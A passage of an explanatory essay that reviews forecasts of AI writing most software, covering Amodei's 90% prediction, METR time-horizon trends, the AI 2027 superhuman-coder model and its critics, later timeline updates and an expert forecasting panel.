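Hans Hüttel, a Danish computer scientist, replied in the same magazine that training can't remove some limits of program synthesis. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program satisfies the specification, and ordinary language leaves the specification unclear. The first limit matters less than it sounds because it also applies to human programmers and concerns all possible programs, so an AI could still get 99 ordinary requests in 100 right. The objection about language has held up better, since a more capable model still can't know whether the shop wants to refund $20, $18 or $10 for the scarf.

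Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted in spring 2025 that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, with people keeping the more important part of authorship. His prediction looks likely to come true at some large companies. At Google, the ratio of AI-written to human-written new code rose from about 1:3 to 3:1 in the 18 months to April 2026, tripling twice. Even if it now triples only once a year, Google would reach 19:1, or 95%, around the end of 2027. Businesses with a lot of old code are much further from that level.

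### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months (by September 2025) and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve (by March 2026).

The industry as a whole fell far short of both. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but better studies also found shares far below 90%. The share was closer to 90% for some kinds of code. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information he wouldn't be surprised if AI drafted 90% of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps. New companies also have no old code to work around, and Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator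 said AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

Amodei replied to his critics that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Redwood Research disagreed even about Anthropic, estimating that AI wrote about half of its merged code. According to Anthropic's later figures, that share passed 90% between May and September 2026, roughly a year late. The forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code by March 2026 was also wrong for the company as a whole, though it was true of some engineers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that by January, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two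 months.

Amodei also said that teams had become roughly ten times as productive. Yet Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, even though it probably wrote most of the committed code at the time. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* cites this modest speedup to argue that the share of lines is a poor measure of progress. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, scores the forecast as false "in the relevant sense" for much the same reason. But Amodei's forecast was about the share of code, and on that measure he was right about the direction but much too early.

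| Forecast | Adoption | Share | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh, 2023: programming dies out (no date) | Most programmers use AI, inside AI companies and outside | Most new code at Anthropic and Google; about a third to somewhat over half across the industry | Some teams at AI companies; little evidence elsewhere |
| Amodei, 2025: 90% by September 2025 | Not part of the forecast | Wrong everywhere; Anthropic reached 90% about a year late | Not part of the forecast |
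| Amodei, 2025: nearly all by March 2026 | Not part of the forecast | Wrong at Anthropic, though true of some engineers; far off elsewhere | Not part of the forecast |
| Scott, 2025: 95% by 2030 | Not part of the forecast | Likely at some AI companies; uncertain elsewhere | He expected people to stay in charge |

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Amateur and professional forecasters did better than company leaders when they had a specific test to predict. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people what several measures would show by the end of that year. Most of them worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

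| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real bugs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Of these, forecasters expected too much only on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Mythos Preview closed that gap the following April by scoring 93.9%. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

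The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which matters for the production claim because customers' spending reflects practical use more closely than any test score does. Epoch AI discusses a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The revenue figures are evidence against the second half of that remark, but they are inconclusive because a company can pay for an agent long before it trusts the agent to release code.

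### A forecast that lasted a month

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in that survey. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be under about 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Her forecast already allowed for faster progress than the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

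Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but she noted that of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

The new guess may be too high. METR's November update put recent models at about a working week, which is close to the top of her January range and well short of 100 hours. Forecasts that extended the older trend did worse. Redwood Research had calculated that this trend implied 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached both in May.

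Cotra also doubts that the measure means much beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But a project that would take one programmer a year usually consists of many shorter tasks. If all large projects could be fully divided this way, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could build software of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. She expects this to work only partly, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

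### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

The most detailed forecast of AI programmers is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It counts an AI as a superhuman coder if a leading AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. At a company with 100 research engineers, the agents would do as much coding as 90,000 engineers as good as its best.

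One method extends METR's trend. In March 2025, the best model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the forecasters assumed that it doubled every 4.5 months. They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central value was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years, because he thought METR's tidy tasks made AI look better than it was. They also gave a 40–45% chance that progress speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. These choices matter a great deal:

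| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

These dates use only the central values. The full simulation also adds about four months for making the agents fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release, and accounts for AI speeding up research.

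The other method starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems in the AI Digest survey. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which reached 1.5, about the level of the best human, in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at 2024's rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same:

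| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Code bases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests provided, and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
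| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The totals are rough because every estimate has a long upper tail, so adding central values understates the sum. The third row gives the time AI would need to go from solving contest problems to handling the shop manager's one-sentence request. Lifland estimated six months and FutureSearch a year and a half, one of the widest disagreements in the table.

After adjusting for factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median date of 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, Jurkovic 2028 and FutureSearch 2033. The scenario's date of 2027 was earlier than all three medians, though the forecasters considered it one of the most likely single years.

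### Criticisms of the coder forecast

If each doubling is assumed to be shorter than the last, the horizon can become infinite by a finite date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon then becomes infinite in December 2028, whether AI starts from tasks of 15 minutes or 15 seconds. In that version of the model, the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly on current ability. Lifland's forecast was also sensitive to changes in the models. When he revised them in response to feedback in May 2025, a month after publication, both of his median dates moved later by two years.

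The accelerating curve was also too optimistic at first. In August 2025, tdko pointed out that it put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had so far reached only 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November, a ninth of the prediction. But by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was at just over three hours, so AI was about half a year behind the curve and catching up.

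*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the data, noting that METR had only 14 tasks of the lengths that then separated the best models, mostly security puzzles and machine-learning exercises. AI companies train their models for these kinds of tasks, so a company could improve its result without making its model better at other work. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) accepts that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November update showed no sign of a slowdown yet.

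### The authors' updates

The AI Futures Project has since changed its model and the milestones it forecasts. One milestone is now an "automated coder", which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, and it could be reached while people still check the code. Another is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

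| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (Lifland) |
| Late 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 (Lifland's model) |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

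AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland's forecast date moved earlier in early 2026 by about as much as Kokotajlo's. The much larger move in November followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's recent pace of progress was 1.9 times its earlier pace and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of this below 4%.

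They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. Their main model, using only the runs that matched the 1.7, gave February 2027. An AI that can replace the best researchers could presumably also do their coding, so these dates imply a very capable AI programmer by then, at least inside the company that built it.

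The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Some of the remaining evidence came from informal polls. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's earlier trial gives good reason to doubt such estimates. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

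OpenAI's own target is slightly later: it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

### From tenfold a year to routine use

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 times a year, and 2^3.33 is about 10. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and assumes, as in the earlier example, that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long:

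| Required success rate | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 80% | 8 hours | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 20 hours |

Task lengths here are in working time. On these numbers, an agent in late 2028 would fail at only 1% of tasks that take two or three days, which covers a large part of what programmers do. Progress would be much slower with the older doubling time of seven months. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calculated in early 2026 that the older doubling time implied week-long tasks in 2028 and month-long ones in 2029.

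To get from the table to AI that routinely writes production code, one has to assume several more things:

- The pace holds for two more years, despite limits on computing power.
- Agents improve as fast on ordinary work as on METR's tasks.
- They become dependable as quickly as they become able to do longer tasks. At OpenAI this didn't happen between March and October 2026.
- Somebody has decided what the software should do, or the agent knows when to ask.
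- The company can tell good results from bad ones without a person reading everything.
- The agents are worth what they cost. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use in October cost $2,400 at list prices, six times what eight hours of work would cost at METR's $50 an hour. For the heaviest tenth of users, it was at least $23,000, as TechRadar reports.
- The company is willing to release code that nobody has read, and its customers, insurers and regulators allow it.

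A straight line on METR's chart supports only the first of these seven assumptions. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all seven would hold only 21% of the time. But more capable agents would make several of them more likely at once, so the true chance is higher.

### What the expert panel expected

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute was much more cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and members of the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks of eight hours or more on METR's test. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

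| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so nearly all of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

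AI may already have reached an 80% horizon of eight hours. A 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of eight hours if the success curve has the slope measured for GPT-5, or about three and a half hours if it has the flatter slope measured for Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from the lower figure, AI would reach eight hours around March 2027 at the current pace. That would be about three years before the experts' median forecast and at least nine months before the superforecasters'.

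The experts' two median answers also imply very different rates of progress. The increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours would take eight months, while the increase from 3.4 to 8 hours would take more than three years, although each is 1.2 doublings. Some experts may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027. They may also have answered "2030" because it sounded reasonable, as Alexander suspected of respondents to earlier surveys.

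### The slower and faster views

People who expect a long transition mostly accept the benchmark results but doubt that they carry over to production work. A request like the shop's partial refund leaves the important decisions unmade. Reviewers are already the bottleneck at many firms, and faster agents give them more to read. Someone also has to be responsible for the code. If it refunds the wrong customers, the shop bears the loss and can't discipline or sue the agent. Companies such as banks run decades-old systems whose rules are partly known only to their staff, and a mistake there costs far more than in a new app. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts the large economic effects of AI decades away. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' failures on METR's open-ended tasks.

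Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers the strongest quantitative support for this view. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that agents can now do. He concedes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If each doubling took 3.6 months, AI would close the gap in about two years, so its size matters much less than how fast agents improve on real work.

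Those who expect a fast transition think better agents will remove most of the obstacles themselves. An agent can ask the manager about the voucher, study the old system, and test and review other agents' code. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the pace of progress. Businesses have stopped checking machines' work before. Hardly any programmer reads the instructions a compiler produces, because compilers so rarely get them wrong. If agents became nearly as dependable, few companies would pay people to read their code either, and insurers could price the risk of the remaining errors.

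The comparison with compilers works only if agents become dependable, and a compiler starts from a precise program, while an agent often starts from a sentence. The growth of agents' 80% horizon on ordinary work inside companies would therefore do most to settle the disagreement. OpenAI's data imply that this horizon rose from about 13 minutes in March 2026 to 16 in October. At that rate, it would double every 23 months and reach eight hours in 2036. If it instead starts doubling every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, it would reach that length in spring 2028. The starting figures are rough, but the two paths would already differ clearly by April 2027, when the horizon for OpenAI's agents would be about 50 minutes on the faster path and 19 on the slower one.
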